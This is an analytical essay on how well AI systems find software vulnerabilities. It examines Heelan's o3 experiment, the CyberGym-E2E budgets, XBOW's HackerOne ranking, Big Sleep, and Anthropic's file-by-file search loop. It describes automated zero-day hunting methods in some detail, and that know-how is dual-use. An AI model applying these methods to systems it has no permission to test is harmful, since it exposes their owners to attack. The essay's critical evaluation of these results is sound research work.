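The contest changed between the semifinal and the final, so the rise from 37% to 86% in a year doesn't show how much AI improved. Semifinal systems ran in a tightly restricted environment, while finalists ran their own cloud installations. The projects were different, only the seven strongest teams remained, and the organisers had filled part of the final with vulnerabilities that a fuzzer could find. Better models may still explain a good part of the rise.

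After the final, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million for using their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that by the end of this phase, in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000. A team could earn at most $10,000 per project and $200,000 overall, so the rules rewarded working on many projects.

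These results are more relevant to real software than the 54 planted finds, but they are weaker evidence of the chance of success per attempt. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the teams missed, and the report has no count of false alarms. The teams also had to alter their systems, because maintainers need readable explanations rather than the output sent to the contest's scoring program, and because real projects accepted a wider range of inputs. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine the software inside medical devices, usually without the source code.

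### One flaw sought a hundred times

A contest run once can't show how often a system would succeed on repeated tries. Sean Heelan measured this for one vulnerability in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). While examining ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, he had found a "use-after-free" by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when the memory may already hold something else.

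Heelan wanted to know whether o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released, would have found it. He used no agent and no tools. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, a short explanation of ksmbd and instructions to look for use-after-free flaws, and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight runs and reported no bug in 66. Another 28 reports were false alarms. (The numbers add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

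If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, ten independent runs would find it about 57% of the time and 29 runs about 91% of the time. This is practical, since each run takes only one request. But someone would have to read the reports, and about one in five was right.

Heelan also tried two older Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. He takes the difference between eight and three as a two- to threefold improvement, but two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Sonnet 3.5's true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%.

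He then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and asked another 100 times. It found the known flaw once. The fall from eight to one is harder to put down to luck, and it shows that adding more code to a single attempt can lower the chance of finding each flaw in it, a drawback of breadth that the formula leaves out.

The long request was also far less efficient. It contained about 100,000 tokens and the short one about 27,000, so the model read roughly 10 million tokens per hit with the long request and 340,000 with the short one. Separate short requests for each command would have used fewer tokens per hit unless there were more than about 30 commands. The long request produced only one hit, so the true ratio could be very different, but the result suggests that a search should cover a large program in many small pieces.

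One of the reports from the longer test described a similar flaw, later designated CVE-2025-37899, that Heelan had not known about. Finding it required realising that two connections could share a session, and that one could discard data while the other was still using it. Heelan estimates there were about 50 useless reports for each useful one.

The discovery also showed that his proposed fix for the first flaw would not have worked, for the same reason, although he had used session sharing in earlier work. When he went back to o3's reports on the first flaw, some contained the same mistake and others did not. Repeating the request had therefore produced different ideas, some better than his.

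Heelan concluded that language models are closer to a human code auditor than to a fuzzer in creativity, flexibility and generality. That fairly describes the best reports, but he had also supplied a lot of guidance. He knew which kind of flaw to ask for and which component to examine, and he included called functions to exactly the depth needed to understand the flaw. He chose this setup because an automatic tool could do the same for every command, though the tool would not know in advance how deep to go.

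### Success by budget

A single vulnerability is a small sample. *CyberGym* (2025) collected 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects, gave agents a description of each and asked for an input that would trigger it. The best combination of agent and model without extended reasoning succeeded 17.9% of the time. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), removed the description. The agent gets a project, typically with about 1,800 files and 613,000 lines of code, and has to find a vulnerability, prove it with a crash and write a patch that passes the project's tests.

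Shi and colleagues first ran 615 tasks of at most 90 minutes each and measured how often four models completed the whole job at different spending limits.

| Model | $1 per task | $2 per task | $5 per task | $10 per task | No spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not tested |
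| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not tested |

For most of the models, each extra dollar spent on a task bought less additional success. With $100 to spend on Gemini 3 Pro, one could work on 50 tasks at $2 each and expect about six successes, or on ten tasks at $10 each and expect about two. Nosco's human teams also showed the advantage of breadth. That advantage has a limit, because an agent has to read a certain amount of code before it can find anything. Claude Opus 4.5, which cost more per token, achieved almost nothing for $1, so spreading its budget over more projects at that level would have wasted the money.

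Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at about 10.5% as its budget grew, but newer models did much better. With a $10 limit, GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of the tasks, against 20.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Without a spending limit, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.6%, against 34.1% for Opus 4.5. The comparison is not exact because the later models worked on an enlarged set of 920 tasks, but the gains from a new model were far larger than the six points GPT-5.2-Codex gained when its budget doubled from $5 to $10. This is some of the best evidence that persistence alone does not explain AI's success. Persistence still mattered a lot, since Opus 4.6 completed only 37.9% with a $10 limit.

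On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests how well models find and patch security bugs, the leading model in November 2026 scored 80.36% at $3.66 per test. MiMo V2.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 75.36% at $0.05 per test, so someone could make over 70 attempts with MiMo for the price of one with the leader. The scores don't show whether extra attempts would solve any of the tasks that MiMo failed.

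Shi and colleagues found that when an agent simply retried tasks it had failed, it failed the vast majority of them again. Similarly, the second run in *Patch-to-PoC* solved only seven of the 44 kernel flaws that the first run had missed.

Guidance made second attempts more useful. Shi and colleagues gave each failed agent a summary of its first run and an explanation of what had gone wrong, then let it start over. Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. In this benchmark an automatic check could supply much of that explanation, but a search that finds nothing gives the agent much less to learn from.

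Two results on how much repeated runs vary seem to conflict, but both can be right. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent answers over three runs on known flaws in web software, and compares most of the models to a coin flip. In tests by Tal and colleagues, most of the flaws that Snyk's scanner had also flagged came up in every run. A conventional scanner recognises familiar patterns, and a model that finds such a pattern once will probably find it every time. Repetition helps most with flaws that a model finds about half the time, since three independent tries would raise the chance of finding one from 50% to 88%.

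### What a known answer leaves out

The agents in *CyberGym-E2E* often found something other than the vulnerability the testers had in mind. GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of tasks, but its patch also stopped the original crash in only 22.2%. In some of the other successes it had found a different vulnerability in the same project, and in some it may have found another effect of the same mistake. Finding any flaw in a large program is much easier than finding a particular one. An attacker may need only a flaw that serves the purpose, but defenders who want to fix everything have to find the particular ones as well.

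All 920 flaws in the benchmark came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so automated tools had already found every one. All were memory errors that cause a detectable crash. A high score therefore shows that agents can find the sort of bug that fuzzing finds, but doesn't show how well they would do on bugs that fuzzing missed. Tests that use planted flaws have a similar weakness, because somebody had to think of each flaw first.

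A model may also have read about old flaws in its training data. Shi and colleagues compared vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on those disclosed before and 18.8% on those disclosed after. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which the researchers treat as statistically insignificant, though a gap of that size would matter if it were real. An agent with an internet connection could also look the answer up, so *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports cutting off its agent's network access during CyberGym.

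Shi and colleagues also leave some doubt about how much help the agents had. They state that the full task withholds all information about the flaw, but their account of typical successful runs begins with the agent reading a description of it.

How much help the models received mattered a great deal in a 2026 dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found serious flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argued that the model matters less than people think. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight other models it tested could recognise the FreeBSD flaw, including a small one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that this does not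 show that a cheap model could find the same flaw in a large codebase.

*Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, ran each model eight times with either a single function or the whole file. The models did poorly on whole files. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the right function in the FreeBSD file in seven of eight runs, but only after correcting a wrong first answer. One of DeepSeek's models described a bug correctly but then concluded that the code was not vulnerable.

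Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports a more favourable result from three runs per flaw. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, but only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three. With so few runs, GPT-5.4's chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw could still be well above zero. Vidoc Security put the cost at under $30 per file, so searching every file of a typical project in *CyberGym-E2E* could cost up to about $54,000, mostly for files that the testers in these experiments had already ruled out.

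## XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

A bug bounty differs from a test with planted flaws because the targets are live systems that other people have usually searched already, and each system's owner decides whether a report is right. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations and ranks the hackers who report through it. In June 2025 the startup XBOW announced that its AI system, also called XBOW, had reached first place in the US ranking.

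### From prepared tasks to live websites

Oege de Moor, a former Oxford professor who had overseen the coding assistant Copilot at GitHub, founded XBOW in January 2024. He wanted to automate penetration testing, in which hackers try to break into a client's systems with permission. He estimated that such a test costs $18,000 on average and takes a few weeks for one system, so companies do it too rarely (*One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, a Bloomberg report in The Star).

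The first public measurement came in August 2024. XBOW had penetration-testing firms write 104 new web-hacking tasks, each hiding a secret string, and hired five professional testers to attempt them. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports that the system solved 85% of the tasks. The most senior tester, Federico Muttis, with over 20 years of experience, also solved 85%, and the next best solved 59%. On the hardest tasks, Muttis came first and the system second. All five testers together solved 87.5%.

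The testers had 40 hours, while the system took 28 minutes. Forty hours for 104 tasks is about 23 minutes each, so the testers may have run out of time on tasks they could have solved, and the experiment measured speed as well as skill. False alarms were also not a problem, because obtaining the secret string confirmed that an attack had worked.

XBOW next searched open-source web applications, with access to their source code, and found zero-days. Other people in the field asked how it would do on live websites whose code it couldn't read, and the company turned to HackerOne. By February 2025 it ranked eleventh in the US, having submitted 65 reports since September, 20 of them on critical flaws. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins passed on these figures in *Welcome, Hackbots*, which announced rules for "hackbots", his name for AI hacking systems. Their operators could earn bounties, but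 human experts had to confirm every finding before submitting it.

### What the ranking rewards

Hackers on HackerOne compete on reputation, a points score described in HackerOne's *Reputation*. A report earns 7 points when the programme triages it, meaning it accepts the flaw as real and queues it for repair. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payment. A duplicate of another person's report earns at most 2 points. An "informative" report, which the programme notes but sees no need to act on, earns nothing. A "not applicable" report loses the hacker 5 points unless they withdraw it. The exact values may have been different in mid-2025.

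Under these rules, submitting a report that is probably wrong can still raise a hacker's expected score. In a programme without bounties, a valid report earns 7 points and an invalid one loses 5, so a hacker gains points overall if more than 42% of their reports are valid. With even the smallest bounty, that threshold falls to 23%. HackerOne restricts how many reports a hacker can submit when their reputation drops, but someone who submits many reports and is right half the time will still climb the ranking.

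Prins told Bloomberg that the ranking measures how many vulnerabilities a hacker has found and how important each one is. Importance seems to affect the score mainly through the size of the bounty. In a programme that pays no bounties, a critical flaw earns the same 7 points as a minor one.

HackerOne publishes many rankings, which users can filter by period and by paid or unpaid programmes. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* also describes separate lists for countries and for severe flaws. In June, XBOW claimed first place on the US list by reputation, which includes only hackers who have chosen to appear under that country. The company didn't name the period, but it said its first place was surprising because it had no backlog of undecided reports from earlier quarters. This suggests that the list covered the second quarter of 2025.

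In August, XBOW's head of security, Waisman (2025), wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had reached first place globally for the second quarter. That would put it ahead of hackers in every country, not only those on the US list. But the quarter had ended in June, and Waisman doesn't explain why XBOW reached first place weeks later or which global list he means. HackerOne was by then preparing to rank companies separately from individuals, so the choice of list affects how many human competitors XBOW had beaten.

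### How XBOW worked through the programmes

HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and the startup XBOW didn't have the resources to test them all. Much of its *The Road to Top 1* is therefore about choosing which ones to test.

Each programme lists the websites that hackers may test and the kinds of report it accepts. XBOW used language models, with some manual work, to turn these documents into a database. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules forbade automatic scanners.

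The company then expanded the list of websites and scored each one on factors such as whether it had login forms, how many pages a visitor could reach, what technology it used and whether it was protected by a filter. Large organisations often run several near-identical copies of a site, for example to test changes. XBOW grouped these copies by comparing the sites' text and screenshots, so that the system wouldn't keep finding the same flaw.

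The system then attacked the selected sites, looking for particular classes of flaw. When it found a possible flaw, a validator checked it. For cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in an automated browser and checked whether the test code had run. For some other flaws, XBOW used a language model as the validator.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works at XBOW, attributes its success to checks that don't rely on a language model's opinion. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he says there are "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" when they claim to have found a vulnerability. Such checks can make a search useful when most of its reports would otherwise be false alarms, as in the earlier example where a validator raised precision from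 9% to 82%.

Finally, XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submitting it, as HackerOne's rules required.

The first steps are clearly a search for breadth, but people supplied a good deal of insight by deciding which signs make a website promising, which classes of flaw to seek and how to check for each class. Persistence is harder to judge because XBOW's account has no figures for how many sites the system attacked, how often it tried each one, what this cost, or how many candidates the validators and staff threw out. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can work out the chance of success per attempt.

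### What became of nearly 1,060 reports

By June 2025 XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gave the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Reports | Reputation points for each |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved (the programme has dealt with the flaw) | 130 | 7, plus any bounty points |
| Triaged (accepted, but not resolved) | 303 | 7, plus any bounty points |
| Duplicate | 208 | 2 at most |
| Informative | 209 | 0 |
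| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if withdrawn |
| New or pending | 158 | none yet |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, and XBOW doesn't account for the other 16 or so.

Lbath and colleagues later wrote that HackerOne programmes had judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine. The 886 are the 1,044 reports minus the 158 without a verdict, and the 72% consists of the 641 that were resolved, triaged or duplicates. "Closed" is a loose word for the 303 triaged reports, which XBOW itself seems to have counted among the 45% of its findings still awaiting resolution. But programmes had at least reviewed and accepted them.

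Duplicates make up 208 of the 641 genuine reports, so about 32% described flaws that other people had already found. The true share may be a little lower, because HackerOne's *Report States* allows programmes to mark reports as duplicates when one fix settles several of them, and some of those could all have come from XBOW. Of all 886 reports, 433 (49%) were both genuine and new.

A duplicate still shows that the system could find the flaw, but the share of duplicates is also evidence of how difficult the flaws were. One estimate is that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. Somebody else had found a third of the flaws here, so as a group they probably weren't among the difficult ones. The comparison is rough, because the two percentages measure different things and the zero-days in that estimate come from a very unusual collection.

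XBOW's summary is more favourable than its results. The company wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, although they had classed 245 as informative or not applicable. It explains that many of the informative reports went to programmes that exclude certain classes of flaw, or flaws in other companies' products. Those reports could have been technically correct, in which case 72% understates how often XBOW was right. But staff had already reviewed every report, so the AI and its validators would have scored lower without that review.

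In the 90 days before the announcement, programme owners rated 54 of XBOW's submissions as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. Two thirds of these 885 ratings were medium or low. Programmes had accepted only 641 reports as genuine, so at least 244 of the ratings were for reports they had rejected or not yet decided on.

Since the winter, XBOW had gone from 65 reports over several months to about ten a day, and the critical share had fallen from 31% to 6%. The earlier severity ratings may have been the company's own, which would exaggerate the drop. Even so, the number of critical reports rose less than threefold while the total rose nearly fourteenfold. XBOW moved from eleventh to first mostly by reporting far more flaws of ordinary severity.

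Some individual finds were more impressive, such as a previously unknown vulnerability that affected over 2,000 machines running GlobalProtect, the remote-access software of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Breadth helps here too, because anyone who finds a flaw in a widely used product can look for it wherever the product runs.

### Objections to the first place

Vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs) accept reports but pay no bounties, so people who live off bounties have little reason to spend days on them. Critics suspected that XBOW had collected easy flaws in these programmes, which are common on HackerOne. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) covers the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, and 298 of them paid no bounty. XBOW's figures support the critics' suspicion, since the company says that VDPs had triaged most of its 303 unresolved reports.

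Those 303 reports were worth about 2,100 points at 7 points each. A hacker who found only flaws that earn the largest bounties, worth 57 points per report, would need 37 reports to match that. XBOW also worked in paid programmes and in private ones that hackers can join only by invitation, and de Moor named Amazon, Disney, PayPal and Sony among the companies to which it had reported bugs. But XBOW's rank on bounties alone can't be worked out without a count of its paid and unpaid reports.

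This is a good objection to the claim that AI had caught up with the best hackers, but it barely weakens the claim about breadth. A system that can test all the software that skilled people neglect will find many flaws, even if it is no better than those people at any one site.

The ranking also favours hackers who submit more reports, because it adds up points instead of averaging them. HackerOne publishes two other measures, Signal for the accuracy of a hacker's reports and Impact for their severity. XBOW might have stood out less on those, because 28% of its judged reports were marked informative or not applicable and most of its severity ratings were medium, though this depends on how other hackers score.

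Futurism doubted that XBOW was "fully autonomous", since it thought such claims usually turn out to be more complicated in practice. XBOW answered that the system had made every finding automatically and that its staff reviewed reports only to comply with HackerOne's policy. That answer is reasonable for the work on each website, but it leaves out the people who tidied up the programme rules, designed the scoring and withdrew most of the "not applicable" reports, sparing XBOW the 5-point penalty.

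Almost all the numbers come from XBOW, which had just raised $75 million and was selling the product. They are also inconsistent. NYU Tandon gives 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's categories, and XBOW mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" a few lines before its total of nearly 1,060. Still, XBOW couldn't award itself the points, because the programmes decided which reports to accept. Prins also confirmed the first place to Bloomberg. HackerOne has an interest in the story too, since it sells AI tools for sorting reports, but it would gain little from faking its own ranking.

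HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* lists cross-site scripting and several other classes of vulnerability that hackbots could find, in which a given input predictably produces a recognisable result. In the same interview, Prins said that individual researchers still found most of the flaws with serious consequences for a business.

De Moor admitted that the system did poorly with flaws in a product's design. On a medical website, it would need to be told that prescriptions are private, and it wouldn't understand that a doctor may see many patients' prescriptions while a patient may see only their own. When one patient opens another's prescription, the page loads normally, so a validator can recognise the flaw only if somebody has told it who should see what. XBOW was therefore strongest on the flaws that are easiest to check automatically, which would happen even if the model were equally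 good at spotting design flaws.

### After XBOW

XBOW was one of several entrants. PropertyGPT reported 12 new vulnerabilities and $8,256 in bounties by early 2025, about $690 per vulnerability. Other developers built assistants, such as Shift and FUZZ-E, that left the main decisions to a human hacker. In its report for 2025, HackerOne counted more than 560 valid submissions from autonomous agents. XBOW's 433 accepted reports would make up most of that total if HackerOne counted in the same way and over the same period.

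Five months after HackerOne admitted hackbots, Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that hackers wanted its rankings to change because they were "no longer just a competition of individual minds". He praised XBOW's validators but also reported a growing number of false reports from people who used language models without such checks. HackerOne then began listing individuals separately from "collectives", a category that includes companies with AI systems.

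XBOW stopped competing in August 2025. Waisman declared the question whether AI could match human hackers "decisively answered" and said the company would now test customers' software before release, using HackerOne only to try out experimental features. The results support a narrower claim, that for one quarter a company with an AI system collected more reputation points than any hacker on the US list.

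A much larger wave of AI-driven reports came in 2026. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* dates the start of this wave to February and describes the months before as "human-only". That is an odd description given XBOW's earlier reports, but it suggests that hackbots submitted only a small share of the total in 2025. HackerOne, which was handling more reports than ever before, responded by letting programmes require reporters to have a record of accurate reports, changing its code of conduct and, from July, requiring identity checks.

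Other AI companies also took first places. Shinobi topped HackerOne's business ranking in August 2026 with a system that works differently from XBOW's. It studies what an application is for and what each user should be able to do, forms hypotheses about where this might fail, and only then attacks. Shinobi worked on only a handful of programmes at a time. Of the 161 findings it lists, 130 are failures of access control, login or business logic, and only one is an SQL injection, a classic flaw in how a website queries its database.

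A year earlier, de Moor had said that his system did poorly in roughly this area, access control. Shinobi's results are therefore some evidence that AI hackers had gained insight and no longer depended on covering many targets. The company says that programmes accepted about 80% of its reports and marked the rest as duplicates, compared with 49% accepted and 23% marked as duplicates for XBOW. But the company's staff set up each target, checked every finding by hand and mostly chose to submit the severe ones, so the mix of flaws partly reflects their choices. A ranking of businesses also has fewer competitors than one that includes everybody.

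Then in October 2026 Tenzai, an Israeli company founded in 2025 by former intelligence specialists, claimed a first place with a model that anyone can download. In the spring, PLO's *AI của công ty này đã đánh bại 99% con người*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, said that Tenzai's system had finished in the top 1% in six capture-the-flag contests with about 125,000 participants in all, though humans still won every contest. The system used adapted models from OpenAI and Anthropic and cost about $5,000 to run across the six.

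For HackerOne, Tenzai switched to an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that Tenzai came first over three months of searching networks run by government agencies, banks, airlines and others. *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, identifies the model as GLM 5.2 and the period as the third quarter. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 during that quarter, so Tenzai came first without the company's newest model.

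Tenzai's own announcement, which Lbath and colleagues cite, is titled *An open-weight model powered the #1 HackerOne VDP research operation*. Tenzai therefore apparently ranked first among unpaid programmes, the same setting that drew the criticism of XBOW. The result suggests that someone with a good scaffold and enough time can find many flaws there without the strongest available model. It can't show that the model made no difference, because Tenzai's rivals may have spent less, searched fewer programmes or concentrated on the ones that pay.

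## Discoveries in heavily examined code

XBOW earned many of its points on websites that skilled people had little reason to search. By contrast, experts have read the code of SQLite, Firefox and the Linux kernel for years, and fuzzers test it around the clock. The best-documented AI discoveries suggest that the flaws left in such code are not always as hard to find as that scrutiny would imply.

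### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day hunters. In early October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite that could corrupt memory. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

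The team used variant analysis, which starts from a past fix and looks for similar flaws that the fix missed. Attackers do this too, because programmers often repair one instance of a mistake and overlook another. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a change and its description and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. Project Zero thought this suited the language models of the time better than an open-ended search, because it gave them a definite theory to start from.

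The successful run used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent began with a theory about two functions connected with the change. It adapted one of SQLite's tests, but the test failed because the agent's copy of SQLite lacked a component the test needed. The agent then looked for a built-in component to use instead, wrote a new query and crashed the program in a function only loosely related to the change. That function read a field that normally holds a column's number but can also hold −1 as a special marker, and it treated −1 like any other number. The agent had only a vague idea of what it was looking for until the crash, but it then explained the cause accurately.

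Google's OSS-Fuzz service had missed the flaw because it tested SQLite without the component that contained it, and another harness had missed it because it used an older copy of the function. A third setup could have reached the flaw, but few people seem to have used it. The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw, even though AFL's starting examples contained the necessary keywords. AFL is poorly suited to database queries because most random changes make a query invalid. Project Zero thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably have done at least as well as the agent.

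Nobody had properly tested this part of SQLite, a famously well-tested program, so the agent succeeded partly by looking somewhere new. But it also deliberately wrote valid queries and used knowledge of SQLite to pick a suitable component, which random variation can't do. How much each factor mattered is unclear because Project Zero didn't report how many changes or runs failed.

Big Sleep had more guidance in its second well-known SQLite find. In July 2025 Google announced that its threat-intelligence staff had learned that attackers were about to use a flaw only they knew about, and that Big Sleep had located it in time for a fix. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Comparing two versions is a much narrower search than examining all of SQLite, and the attackers had already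 shown that a flaw existed. Joyce doesn't describe the clues, so it is unclear how much Big Sleep contributed.

By October 2026 Big Sleep had reported 87 vulnerabilities, 82 of which had fixes, according to Lbath and colleagues. That 94% fix rate is close to the 93% for the 376 reports that Project Zero's human researchers made from 2019 to 2021. Google evidently selects its reports with care. The total is small for two years, though, and excludes any candidates Google discarded.

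### Carlini's loop

Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, finds vulnerabilities with a simple method, which he described for the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. He downloads a program's source code and sends an agent the same short request once for every file, each time naming a different file as the starting point. Each run writes a report, and a fresh run then checks whether the reported flaw is real. The essay gives the success rate of this process as almost 100%, presumably meaning that almost all the flaws that pass the check are real.

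Changing the starting file helps because identical requests tend to lead a model to the same place. Suppose a program has 100 files, with one easy flaw and ten hard ones, each in a different file. A run without a starting point finds the easy flaw half the time and any particular hard flaw once in 1,000 tries. A hundred such runs would find the easy flaw about 50 times but, on average, only one of the ten hard ones. If each run instead started in a different file, and starting in the right file raised the chance of finding the hard flaw there to 30%, the same 100 runs would find three or four of the hard ones.

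The loop therefore applies breadth within a single program. Heelan's experiment with o3 also supports this approach, since the model did much worse when it had to read more code at once. The agent can still open other files, so it can find flaws that span several of them. Because the loop covers every file, it avoids the problem Wu and colleagues had with Pillow, where a filter excluded most of the real vulnerabilities before the model saw any code.

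Carlini told a security conference in 2026 that he had used the method on the Linux kernel and found several flaws that an attacker could reach over a network. One had been there since 2003. Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, explains that the kernel reserved a fixed space for a certain reply, but an unusual, legal version of that reply could be more than nine times the size of the space. The mistake resembles the one in Postbox, where nobody checked a length, but it is harder to see. The large reply occurs only when two computers compete for the same file, and a reader has to know the file-sharing rules well to think of that case.

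Carlini said he had never found a flaw of this kind himself and that it was "very, very, very hard to do". Lynch counted five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported. Hundreds of other possible crashes were still waiting for a person to check them, as InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) also reported. Carlini refused to send them to the maintainers unchecked, so he didn't regard the model's second opinion as enough.

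He found these flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. When he tried to find them again with two older Anthropic models, which were six and eight months old, the models found only a small fraction. This is good evidence that the model matters as well as the loop, but Lynch gives no numbers.

### The finds of Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced that the model had already found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had given it the latest versions of the projects and standard tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, without instructions on how to use them. They focused on memory errors because crashes make these easy to confirm. The model then sorted the crashes and removed duplicates, and human researchers checked every vulnerability that remained. Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs or the cost.

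In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither produced much. It then searched the project's history, found an old security fix and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. This method is called variant analysis. Google's team had set it up by hand for Big Sleep in 2024, but here the model chose it.

In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, the same two methods failed. The model then searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse and found code that joined text without a proper length check. Fuzzers had seldom reached that line because many conditions had to hold first. A list of risky functions is standard knowledge in the field, and a patient person could have done this search by hand.

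The third flaw was in the image library CGIF. Its code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. The model found that the compression method sometimes adds extra markers, and that with the right image these would make the compressed version too large for the space reserved for it. A fuzzer could run every line of that code and still miss the flaw, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. The CGIF flaw is the clearest case of insight among the three, although Anthropic picked the examples to show what language models can do that other tools can't.

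Firefox was a harder target than most of these projects. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, first had Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in old versions. The model reproduced a high percentage of them, but its training data may have included information about those flaws, so the researchers moved on to the current version. The model reported its first new flaw after 20 minutes. In two weeks the researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They found 22 vulnerabilities, about one for every 270 files. Mozilla rated 14 high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in Firefox during 2025.

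Anthropic later wrote that all 112 Firefox reports were true positives. That can only mean that the bugs were real, since just 22 of them counted as vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's count, the success rate was 100% for finding bugs but about 20% for finding vulnerabilities. The lower figure isn't a failure of the search, because Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send everything, including crashes that might not matter for security.

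### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model that added a step to the loop. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that handles data from the internet would rate highly, and one that only defines constants would get a 1. The researchers started with the highest-rated files and worked down. A final run checked each report and dropped flaws that were real but trivial. Rating the files saves money, but the model may never look for flaws in the low-rated ones.

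| Target | Model | Size of the search | Cost | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Opus 4.6 | Nearly 6,000 files | Not published | 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity |
| OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones |
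| Over 1,000 open-source projects | Mythos Preview | Not published | Not published | 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities |

The OpenBSD flaw, which Sanfilippo used in his argument against Breunig, would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. It combines a missing check that looks harmless with a second mistake that looks unreachable. The second mistake can be reached only because very large numbers wrap around in a comparison, making one number appear both too low and too high. Someone who noticed only one of these facts would have had little reason to report it.

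The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, resembles the one in SQLite. The program numbered the pieces of a video and used a special value to mean "no owner". A crafted video could have enough pieces that one received that value as its number. Fuzzers had run on FFmpeg for years without finding the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit and didn't consider it critical.

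The ages of these bugs are weak evidence that they were hard to find. A flaw can survive for 27 years because it is subtle or because nobody who read that file was looking for flaws. The zero-days in RAND's collection, which long predates the use of language models to find bugs, had also gone undetected for years.

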